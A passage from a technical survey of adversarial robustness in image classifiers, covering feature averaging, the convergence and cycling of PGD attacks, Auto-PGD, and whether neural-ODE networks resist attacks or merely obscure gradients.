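Random noise is far less effective than the attack. Noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate moves the point about 100 units from its centre, ten times as far as the attack does, but changes its distance to the boundary by only about 1 because the noise is spread over 10,000 directions. The classifier therefore does very well on ordinary test data, and its fragility does not show up there.

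Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that training can lead to almost exactly this classifier. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on such clusters with ordinary gradient descent and showed that, after finitely many steps, every hidden unit's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. Both groups of units are active where their outputs tie, so each centre is as far from the ReLU network's boundary as from the linear classifier's. For perturbations whose length is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, the network's robust accuracy is almost zero.

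This result is more concrete than a statement about KKT points and does not require infinite training, but it relies on strong assumptions. The initial weights and the steps must be very small, the output weights must stay fixed, and $d$ must be at least of order $k^{10}$, which is $10^{10}$ dimensions for ten clusters, ignoring constants. In a synthetic experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than the proof requires, Li and colleagues still found that each hidden unit aligned about equally with all five centres of its class.

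### Finer labels

With only two labels, all the clusters in a class push a hidden unit in the same direction. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the cluster instead. The gradient for output $j$ pulls the unit's weights towards centre $j$ and away from the other active clusters. The predicted probability of each original class is the sum of the predicted probabilities of its clusters.

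They proved that each hidden unit now aligns with a single centre, and that the resulting binary classifier withstands perturbations of length up to order $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The assumptions are otherwise much the same, but the guarantee requires more steps, by a factor of at least order $k^8$.

A network can fit the finer labels and still be fragile. Li and colleagues construct one whose output for cluster $j$ responds to $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all the centres in that cluster's class. It predicts the clusters almost perfectly and has almost no training loss, but for $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, a perturbation of length about 20 moves a point into the wrong class. Finer labels help because gradient descent with them does not end at such a network.

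The remedy also requires knowing the clusters. In photographs, a label such as "cat" may cover many distinct poses and backgrounds, and no data set lists them all.

### An activation that separates the clusters

A different activation can keep the clusters apart without any additional labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU output of a hidden unit by

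$$\frac{\max(0,\, w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|_2^{\,p-1}}.$$

For an input of length 1, this equals the ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$, so the unit responds weakly to inputs that are not well aligned with $w$. With $p = 1$, it is an ordinary ReLU unit.

The difference appears early in training if the initial weights are very small. The hidden units then change direction long before they grow much. For example, a unit that raises the output may lie between two orthogonal positive centres of length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second. With ReLU, both centres pull equally, so the unit turns towards their average. With $p = 3$, the pulls are proportional to the squared cosines, 0.64 and 0.36, and the unit turns towards the first centre, which was already closer. With $p = 2$, the combined pull points along the unit's direction, so the unit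 does not turn.

If each unit ends at a single centre, the small changes that fool the summing classifier no longer add up. At a positive centre with $k = 100$ and $p = 3$, the same perturbation reduces that centre's unit to $0.99^3 \approx 0.97$ of its original output. The 50 negative units together produce $50 \times 0.01^3 = 0.00005$ on the same scale. Min and Vidal proved that this classifier withstands perturbations up to nearly $\sqrt{d/2}$ when the noise is small, compared with about $\sqrt{d/k}$ for the averaging classifier.

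In 2024 they could analyse only the early turning phase, with one training point at each centre. They conjectured that the flow goes on to reach these two classifiers, and supported this with simulations of ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues then proved the ReLU part of this conjecture in their setting. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that gradient flow with the new activation finds an optimally robust classifier when the data form Gaussian clusters around orthogonal centres of equal length. Training uses neither cluster labels nor adversarial examples.

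The flow can thus end at either a fragile or a robust classifier on the same data, depending on the activation.

### Other optimisers and the time that training takes

The margin that training maximises depends on the optimiser. For gradient descent, it is defined relative to the Euclidean norm of the weight vector. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extended the analysis to steepest descent in any norm for homogeneous networks, partly with robustness in mind. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, then studied two optimisers used in practice. With a decaying step size, Adam tends to maximise the margin relative to the largest single weight, while Muon tends to maximise the margin relative to a norm built from the largest singular values of the weight matrices.

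The result for Adam leaves out the small constant that the algorithm normally adds to a denominator for numerical stability. Earlier work that kept the constant found the same Euclidean margin as for gradient descent. The result that applies to a real training run may therefore depend on how small the gradients become compared with that constant.

These margins are still margins in weight space. Even for a linear classifier, dividing the margin by the largest absolute weight gives the distance to the boundary measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The usual attacker is instead limited in the largest change to any pixel, and the distance in that norm is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Training on attacked inputs puts the attacker's norm into the loss. For logistic regression, gradient descent then tends to a robust max-margin direction, as *Adversarial Training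 with Large Step Sizes* (2026) describes.

Even when the limit is robust, training may approach it slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$ on the real line. The best boundary is at 0, and both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to it. Late in training, the boundary is at

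$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2},$$

where $w_1, w_2$ are the units' input weights and $b_1, b_2$ their biases. The numerator approaches a constant $C$ that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. With step size $\eta$, the boundary after $t$ steps is at roughly $C/\ln(\eta t)$. If $C = 0.5$, the error is about 0.054 at $\eta t = 10^4$, and halving it requires $\eta t = 10^8$.

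Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow and contrast it with the guarantees for gradient flow. But the flow obeys the same equations in the late phase and has the same logarithmic rate in its own time, so the finite steps don't cause the slowness. The slowness also has little practical effect in this example, because at $\eta t = 10^4$ the distance from the nearer training point to the boundary is already about 95% of the optimum.

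Slow convergence matters more for the theorems about KKT points, because these theorems describe the limit as training time goes to infinity. To get close to that limit, Vardi and colleagues kept increasing the step size until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. Image classifiers are not ordinarily trained to such a low loss.

### Tests on real images

Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden units to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Each class contains five digits, which play the role of the clusters. Networks with larger $p$ had higher robust accuracy under a strong version of PGD that limits the change to each pixel, and slightly higher clean accuracy. However, the hidden units did not align with individual digits, so the gain did not come from the exact mechanism in the theory. The hidden representations of networks with larger $p$ varied in more directions, so Min and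 Vidal suggest that these networks keep more distinct patterns within each class. They also found a gain on ordinary ten-digit classification, and on photographs from Caltech256, where they trained the two-layer network on features from a fixed, pre-trained residual network.

Li and colleagues tested feature averaging on CIFAR-10 by merging the first five classes into one and the last five into another. They replaced the last layer of a pre-trained 18-layer residual network with a two-layer ReLU network and trained only those two layers. With two labels, the hidden units aligned about equally with the average features of all five classes on their side. With ten labels, each group of units aligned mainly with one class. This matches the theory closely, but it tests only the final layers of a network whose earlier layers had probably already separated the ten classes.

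They also trained the full residual network from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with either two or ten labels, and compared both versions on the two-class task. The networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy under PGD with a Euclidean budget on both data sets, so finer labels help in deep networks too. They may help by preventing averaging, but they could also lead the early layers to learn better features, and the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

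None of these experiments tests whether a deep image classifier approaches a KKT point. The theorem for homogeneous networks also does not cover standard residual networks, because scaling the weights scales the correction each layer adds to its input but not the input itself.

The cluster model also limits how much fragility averaging can explain. With $k$ clusters, the robust classifier withstands perturbations $\sqrt{k/2}$ times as large as the averaging classifier does, a factor of only 2.2 for ten clusters. If an image classifier failed at a hundredth of the achievable distance, averaging alone could explain this only with 20,000 orthogonal clusters. CIFAR-10's pixel space has 3,072 dimensions, so it can contain at most 3,072 orthogonal directions.

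## Do iterative attacks settle, and does it matter?

Researchers who report robust accuracy under PGD usually assume that the attack comes close to the worst perturbation in the budget. The classic evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues. They attacked the same image 20 times, starting from different random points within the budget, and the loss levelled off at similar values after a few steps. For a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images they used 100,000 random starts each, and the final losses still fell within a narrow range, with no outliers.

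Although the final losses were similar, two final images were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the loss dipped along the line between them. The box therefore contains many separate maxima of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher ones. They acknowledged that there could still be a few isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods rarely reach.

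The image can keep moving after the best loss found so far levels off. With the earlier two-pixel loss $d_1 - (d_2 - 0.3)^2$ and a step size of 0.25, PGD alternates from the fourth step on between $(1, 0.5)$, where the loss is 0.96, and $(1, 0.25)$, where it is 0.9975. The maximum is 1, at $(1, 0.3)$. The best loss stays at 0.9975 from the fifth step on, while the second pixel keeps changing.

### Exact repeats within the budget

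PGD's next image depends only on the current one, so if the attack ever returns to an earlier image, it will keep cycling through the same images. It must eventually return to one, because a computer can represent only finitely many images within the box. If PGD starts at the unaltered image with a step of $\varepsilon/4$, each pixel's change is always one of nine multiples of $\varepsilon/4$, apart from rounding. On CIFAR-10, that leaves $9^{3072}$ possible images, or about $10^{2931}$, which is too many to give a useful limit on when the first repeat happens.

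Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, measured how soon repeats occur in practice. They used 12 networks from *RobustBench*, a public collection of robust classifiers and their scores maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. Five of the networks classify ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

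PGD started at the unaltered image, took up to 1,000 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, and stopped as soon as the network gave a wrong label. A second version also stopped as soon as a perturbation repeated. To detect repeats efficiently, Doldo and colleagues stored a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation instead of the perturbation itself. The last column below gives the second version's median number of steps on images whose label it failed to change.

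| Data set | Network | Robust accuracy under PGD (%) | Iterations saved (%) | Median steps on surviving images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 58.15 | 90.8 | 82 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.27 | 91.0 | 79 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S12 | 42.70 | 89.9 | 88 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B with ConvStem | 55.03 | 41.7 | 578 |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 67.52 | 91.8 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed network A | 44.93 | 1.7 | 1,000 |
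| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | 38.93 | 95.6 | 37 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19 | 96.2 | 34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed network B | 40.22 | 1.7 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.01 | 45.7 | 442 |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-L12 | 59.05 | 95.4 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 59.61 | 96.4 | 33 |

Robust accuracy was identical with and without the early stop on all 12 networks. The two must match if the fingerprints are reliable, because the network has already labelled every image in the cycle correctly. The savings, however, are an empirical finding, because the finiteness argument gives no reason to expect PGD to repeat within 40 or 80 steps.

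Successful attacks were much shorter still, with a median of three steps on 11 of the networks and two on the other. Three steps of $\varepsilon/4$ change no pixel by more than three quarters of the budget, so at least half of these images would also have been misclassified with a smaller budget. Because successful attacks are so short, almost all the computation in a 1,000-step evaluation goes into images that PGD never causes the network to misclassify.

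On two CIFAR-100 networks, PGD didn't repeat within 1,000 steps for at least half of the surviving images. Each of these networks combines an ordinary network with a robust one, and a third network sets how much weight each gets. Doldo and colleagues don't explain why PGD fails to repeat on them. Combining networks can't be the whole reason, because PGD repeated quickly on MixedNUTS, which also combines two. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 500 made little difference, lowering robust accuracy on these two networks by less than 0.1 percentage points.

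### What a cycle looks like

Many of the cycles had length two. Longer ones also occurred, more often on the CIFAR data sets than on ImageNet. In one cycle of length two on a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled at about 0.7. All the gradient entries were nonzero, so the similarity was $1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the fraction of signs that differed. This gives $q \approx 0.15$, which means that about 460 of the 3,072 pixel values alternated between two values. The others received the same sign at every step, so they must have stayed at their limits, because otherwise they would not have returned to the same value every two steps.

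In this sense most of the image had settled. Doldo and colleagues describe the attack as moving toward a maximum outside the budget while clipping holds it on the boundary. They saw no cycles in the interior, and suspect this is because most of a high-dimensional box's volume lies near its boundary. A simpler explanation is that a single pixel at its limit puts the whole image on the boundary, and sign steps bring many pixels to their limits within a few iterations. In the two-pixel example, the cycle lies on the boundary because $d_1 = 1$, although the pixel that jumps is far from its own limit.

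The early stop also triggers at fixed points, since an image that a step leaves unchanged counts as a repeat. The savings in the table therefore don't show how many attacks reached a fixed point and how many kept cycling. They also have little bearing on adversarial training, where attacks usually have 7 to 20 steps and end before a repeat would typically occur.

### Why sign steps need not converge

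Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that sign steps can fail to converge even on a convex problem. Because an attacker maximizes the loss, the problem is convex when the loss is concave, as in the two-pixel example.

Shrinking the steps gradually would be enough in that case, because the loss is smooth. It may not be enough when the loss has kinks. Take

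$$\ell(d) = -|d_1 - d_2| - \tfrac12 |d_1 + d_2|,$$

whose maximum is at $(0,0)$, and start at $(0.6, 0.4)$. The first term has the steeper slope, so it decides both signs. The two pixels always move in opposite directions and $d_1 + d_2$ stays at 1. However small the steps are, the loss never rises above $-0.5$, unless a step happens to land exactly on $d_1 = d_2$. An ordinary gradient step would also reduce the sum, because it keeps the contribution of the second term.

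Tao and colleagues replace the sign with a scaling based on earlier steps. Their attack, AdaMI, accumulates past gradients into a momentum vector and divides each entry by the square root of a running average of its past squares. The step size also falls as $1/\sqrt t$. They prove that on a concave loss with bounded gradients, the loss at the average of the images visited approaches the maximum. The proof does not cover the last image, which an attacker would normally use.

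They defend the assumption of concavity by noting that the budget is small. However, a concave function can't be lower between two points than at both of them, and Mądry and colleagues found such dips between maxima of the loss for the same image. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the losses on which researchers normally run PGD.

The experiments also give little reason to think that convergence matters for a direct attack. Tao and colleagues ran ten-step attacks on an undefended ResNet-34, using 1,000 ImageNet images. PGD fooled the network on 98.7% of them, while AdaMI and an older attack that combines momentum with sign steps both reached 100%. The attacks differed more when the images were transferred to other networks. On Inception-v3, for example, sign steps without momentum succeeded on 20.6% of images, the older momentum attack on 36.8%, and AdaMI on 38.4%, so adding momentum helped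 far more than replacing the sign.

### Auto-PGD

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) had already identified the fixed step size as a weakness of PGD. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the box, and reduces it when progress slows. Each move is three quarters of the usual PGD move plus one quarter of the previous move, with the result clipped to the budget.

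The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which with 100 iterations fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best image so far. Croce and Hein included the second condition to keep the attack from getting stuck in cycles.

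In the two-pixel cycle, only half of the steps increase the loss, so the first condition applies. Without momentum, the attack resumes at $(1, 0.25)$ with a step of 0.125. It then alternates between 0.25 and 0.375 in the second pixel, which is no better, so it halves the step again. The next step takes it to $(1, 0.3125)$, where the loss is 0.9998.

The same happened on real networks. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, run at seven fixed step sizes, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including those of Mądry and colleagues. At every fixed step size, the average loss levelled off below the value Auto-PGD reached. Where PGD's loss levels off therefore depends partly on the step size, so similar losses from many starts are weaker evidence that the attack is near a maximum than they first appeared.

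However, the effect on robust accuracy was small. Across 43 networks, average accuracy was 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$, the fixed-step version that most often did best, and 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss.

### A doubtful comparison

Doldo and colleagues claim that plain PGD is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD. They compared PGD with up to 500 steps from a single start against Auto-PGD with 500 iterations and five random restarts, using cross-entropy for both. The last column below gives AutoAttack scores from Croce and colleagues. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines two versions of Auto-PGD, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. It counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger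 attack.

| Network | PGD | Auto-PGD, as run by Doldo and colleagues | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, mixed network A | 45.02 | 56.48 | 38.72 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93 | 38.46 | 35.08 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19 | 48.41 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, mixed network B | 40.30 | 51.01 | 35.15 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.02 | 69.35 | 59.53 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05 | 70.09 | 57.58 |
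| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 59.61 | 58.38 | 56.66 |

Croce and Hein tested the same WideResNet-28-10 with Auto-PGD alone, using the same loss and budget, and one run of 100 iterations without restarts left 61.74% accuracy. Doldo and colleagues used five restarts, which should make the attack at least as strong, so their figure of 69.35% suggests a problem in how they ran it. The last column alone isn't enough to show that their Auto-PGD figures are wrong, because a single attack should leave a higher accuracy than the combination.

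The other three large gaps in favour of PGD, all above ten points, are suspect for the same reason. On the remaining three networks, the two attacks differ by at most 1.3 points. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that cycling PGD is stronger than Auto-PGD, although PGD with the early stop often needs far less computation for a similar result.

### Measuring how far an attack is from settling

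An attack can cycle very close to a maximum or far from one, and the loss alone doesn't reveal which. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure for this, the first-order stationary condition. Let $x_0$ be the original image, $x$ the current one, $d = x - x_0$ the perturbation and $g = \nabla_x \ell$ the gradient at $x$. The measure is the largest increase in loss that the linear approximation at $x$ predicts anywhere in the box:

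$$c(x) = \max_{\|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (x' - x)^\top g = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - d^\top g .$$

The second form follows because the best $x'$ moves every pixel to its limit in the direction of its gradient. $c$ is therefore the sum, over all pixels, of the steepness of the loss with respect to that pixel times the distance left to its limit. It is zero exactly at the resting points of the continuous attack.

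In the two-pixel cycle with $\varepsilon = 1$, the first pixel is at its limit and adds nothing to $c$. At $(1, 0.25)$, the second pixel has a slope of 0.1 and is 0.75 from its upper limit, so $c = 0.075$. At $(1, 0.5)$, the second pixel has a slope of $-0.4$ and is 1.5 from its lower limit, so $c = 0.6$. FGSM ends at $(1,1)$, where $c = 2.8$. The true maximum is at $(1, 0.3)$, where $c = 0$.

For a concave loss, $c$ is an upper bound on how much the loss can still rise, but it can be loose. The actual shortfalls at the two points of the cycle are only 0.0025 and 0.04. For other losses, $c$ isn't a bound, because it is also zero at saddle points and poor local maxima. An unaltered image whose computed gradient is exactly zero has $c = 0$ too, so gradient masking can give a failed attack a perfect score.

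### When good convergence helps training

Wang and colleagues adversarially trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and grouped the test images by their value of $c$ after ten steps of PGD. Groups with lower values had higher losses and lower accuracy, roughly in proportion. In all 20 individual attacks they also followed, $c$ fell towards zero, while the losses levelled off at very different values. The same loss may therefore be close to the maximum for one image and far below it for another, which makes $c$ more useful for comparing attacks on different images.

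They then varied the attack used in training. With 20 steps, step sizes of $\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/4$ gave the most robust networks, and the values of $c$ in the last epoch were more concentrated near zero than with other step sizes. The loss distributions looked almost the same in all cases. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40, with a step size of $\varepsilon/6$, made little difference. These steps are fairly coarse and can easily leave pixels jumping, so training evidently doesn't require the attack to settle exactly.

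Good convergence helped mainly late in training. When Wang and colleagues used FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network was more robust. PGD also converged better in the later epochs, where the share of attacks with $c$ below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

This led Wang and colleagues to a training method that gradually tightens the requirement. It stops the attack on each image once $c$ falls below a threshold, which starts at about the level FGSM reaches and decreases linearly, reaching zero shortly before training ends. They report that this significantly improves robustness.

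They attribute the harm from strong early attacks to overfitting, citing the very low values of $c$ at epoch 10. But $c$ is proportional to the size of the gradient, so low values may simply mean the loss surface was still flat. The FGSM experiment is better evidence because it changed the early attack and measured the result.

### Following the attack step by step

Some researchers hope to learn more about a network by recording the whole path of an attack instead of only its end. Durgule (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026) tested three such measurements on Fashion-MNIST: the loss at each step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the predicted label first changes. Durgule trained one small architecture with two convolutional layers, once normally and twice adversarially, using budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

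| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 0.1 (%) | Robust accuracy at 0.2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves over 20 steps of PGD, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% and concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness. But the loss curves are from attacks with a budget of 0.1, while the accuracies are for a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 percentage points, so one would expect similar loss curves.

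The abstract also describes the gradient alignment of the two networks as similar, but the average similarity measured at the first step was 0.758 for the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 for the other. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a robust network need not have well-aligned gradients.

High alignment doesn't show that an attack has settled, either. In the two-pixel cycle, the gradient alternates between $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.4)$. The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.89, even though the second pixel reverses direction at every step, because the resting pixel's large, constant gradient dominates the calculation. The cosine similarity of their sign vectors is 0.

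Durgule found that the step of first failure distinguished the networks best. The normally trained network mostly failed at the first step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained with a budget of 0.2. This measurement has a built-in advantage in distinguishing networks by robustness, because the share of images that never fail is itself a robust accuracy. The separation between the two adversarially trained networks should be modest at a budget of 0.1, since about 85% and 89% of the images they classified correctly before the attack survived the stronger evaluation with three random starts.

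### What a repeat rules out

Once PGD returns to an earlier image without having caused an error, continuing with the same step size and loss is certain to fail. Other starts might still succeed, so Doldo and colleagues also tried jumping to a new random point after each repeat, within the same total of 500 steps. These restarts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on the seven CIFAR networks. The result fits the narrow range of final losses that Mądry and colleagues found.

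Changing the loss can make a much larger difference, because the image with the highest cross-entropy in the box may still be classified correctly. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and the other two classes 0.3 each. The loss is 0.92, and the classification is still correct. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and the other two 0.5 and 0.05, which causes a misclassification with a loss of 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first perturbation and fail to change the classification.

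Croce and Hein therefore proposed another loss, the difference of logits ratio. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

This loss is positive only if the label is wrong, and it doesn't change if a defender multiplies all the scores by a constant. In the example it is $-1$ for the first perturbation and about 0.05 for the second. Across the 43 networks, switching to this loss lowered the average accuracy under PGD with momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$ from 54.84% to 50.47%, about five times the drop from adapting the step size alone. Auto-PGD with the new loss lowered it further, to 48.53%. Some of the 43 networks mask their gradients, so the average gain is larger than it would be on sound defences.

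Even with a good loss, an attack can miss adversarial examples if the gradients never lead to the part of the box that contains them. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, both versions of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack left an accuracy of 90.57%, while the random search, which uses no gradients, left 88.56%. The gradient attacks had therefore missed some misclassified images within the budget. This shows that the caveat of Mądry and colleagues about isolated maxima was justified, but it doesn't refute their conjecture, which concerned only attacks that use gradients.

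How quickly PGD repeats is also a poor predictor of how much it misses. On CIFAR-100, half of the surviving images on WideResNet-70-16 showed a repeat within 34 steps, and AutoAttack's score is 5.5 points lower than PGD's. On mixed network A, where most attacks never repeated, the gap is 6.2 points. For four of the five ImageNet networks, the two scores are within a point of each other, about the difference that chance could produce given that AutoAttack was run on fewer test images. The exception is MixedNUTS, which scores 67.5% under PGD and 58.5% under AutoAttack, although PGD repeated sooner there than on any other ImageNet network.

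## Do stable networks withstand stronger attacks?

Many stable designs pass the image through a numerical solver, and a gradient attack must compute its gradients through the same solver. High accuracy under PGD can therefore mean either that the network is robust or that the solver has made those gradients unreliable. The first reports of robust neural ODEs used only FGSM and PGD.

### Neural ODEs against ordinary networks

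*On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) compared neural ODEs with ordinary convolutional networks of about the same size on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImgNet10 (a ten-class set of photographs from ImageNet). The researchers trained each network three times and attacked only images that it had classified correctly.

After training on clean images, the neural ODE had 30.9% accuracy on SVHN under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, compared with 5.4% for the ordinary network. For the PGD tests, Yan and colleagues also trained on images with random noise. The table gives average accuracies under PGD in per cent. TisODE is their improved neural ODE.

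| Data set | Budget | Ordinary network | Neural ODE | TisODE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 32.9 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| SVHN | 3/255 | 32.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| ImgNet10 | 3/255 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 31.1 |
| ImgNet10 | 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

The neural ODE has a clear advantage on MNIST and SVHN. On ImgNet10 the advantage is about one point, which is within the variation between training runs.

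Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that trajectories of a differential equation never cross. On a line, a trajectory that starts between two others must therefore end between them. But this doesn't limit how far apart the outer two can move. Trajectories of $\dot z = 5z$ never cross, yet two that start 0.01 apart are 1.48 apart at time 1. In more than one dimension, a trajectory can also go around its neighbours.

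TisODE makes two changes. The right-hand side $f$ no longer depends on time, and training adds a steady-state loss,

$$L_{ss} = \sum_i \Big\| \int_T^{2T} |f(z_i(t))|\, dt \Big\|_2,$$

where $z_i(t)$ is the trajectory of training image $i$ and $T$ is the time at which the network reads its output. The loss is small if the state hardly moves after $T$. To see why this might help, suppose a perturbation moves the starting state to a point that the clean trajectory reaches at some later time $T' \le T$. Because $f$ does not depend on time, the perturbed state then follows the same path with a head start of $T'$. It ends at $z(T+T')$ instead of $z(T)$, and the integral bounds the distance between the two.

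This argument covers only perturbations along the image's own trajectory, but an attacker can choose any direction. For example, if $f(z) = (0,\, 5z_2)$ and a training image has state $(1, 0)$, the state never moves, so the steady-state loss is zero. Yet a perturbation of 0.01 in the second coordinate grows to 1.48 by time 1. The loss is low whenever the state is at rest, even if the resting point is unstable. This may be why TisODE gained only 0.2 to 2.7 points over the plain neural ODE.

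The absolute accuracies are also low. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, TisODE had 13.2% accuracy under PGD, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 88.56% under AutoAttack's random search.

### When the solver hides the gradient

A later network, SONet, seemed to do far better. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind FI-ODE, introduced it in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. Each SONet block couples two sets of states through a weight matrix and the negative of its transpose, so that without the activation function the state would only rotate. A variant, SOBlock, replaces only the first layer of a residual network with such a block.

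Their theorem that the blocks are stable relies only on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which do not rule out temporary growth. The theorem also requires a small positive damping term, but this term is zero in the main experiments.

Huang and colleagues trained both networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they trained a ten-layer residual network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. The budget was 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255. These are the accuracies in per cent for the wider version of each network:

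| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

Under 20 steps of PGD, both stable networks beat the adversarially trained one by more than 16 points, and their clean accuracy is also much higher. Under the other attacks, CW and SPSA, the adversarially trained network does better than both. CW (Carlini and Wagner) also follows gradients, but its loss is based on the margin between scores instead of cross-entropy. SPSA uses no gradients and instead estimates a direction by changing the image slightly at random and observing how the scores respond.

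SPSA is normally a weaker attack than PGD. In the TRADES row, for example, accuracy was 66% under SPSA and 45% under PGD. On SOBlock, however, accuracy was 12% under SPSA and 62% under PGD. SPSA has to estimate the gradient direction that PGD computes, so it should not beat PGD by 50 points, and PGD's gradients on SOBlock must have been misleading. The best evidence that SONet is robust is the 11.20% accuracy it kept under CW, and there is no good evidence that SOBlock is robust.

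Huang and colleagues blame the solver. A fixed-step solver divides the time interval the same way for every image. An adaptive solver takes a trial step, estimates the error by comparing two formulas of different accuracy, and tries a shorter step if the error exceeds a tolerance, so its steps depend on the image.

A small example shows how this can defeat a gradient attack. Suppose the equation is $\dot z = -z$, with a positive starting value $z_0$ and a final time of 1. An Euler step of size $h$ gives $(1-h)z_0$, and a more accurate formula gives $(1 - h + h^2/2)z_0$, so the estimated error is $h^2z_0/2$. With a tolerance of 0.5, the solver accepts a single step of size 1 if $z_0 \le 1$ and outputs 0. For $z_0$ between 1 and 4, it takes two steps of size 1/2 and outputs $z_0/4$. At $z_0 = 0.9$ the gradient is zero, so PGD would not move, although raising $z_0$ to 1.1 changes the output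 from 0 to 0.275.

Smaller tolerances make the jumps smaller. Between jumps, the step lengths can still vary with the image, and a gradient that treats them as constants omits this effect. In one attack with a tolerance of 0.1, the border between the solver's two steps moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 iterations.

Huang and colleagues tested the explanation by training larger networks with different solvers. Dopri5 is a common adaptive solver that compares a fourth-order formula with a fifth-order one.

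| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOBlock | Euler, fixed steps | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
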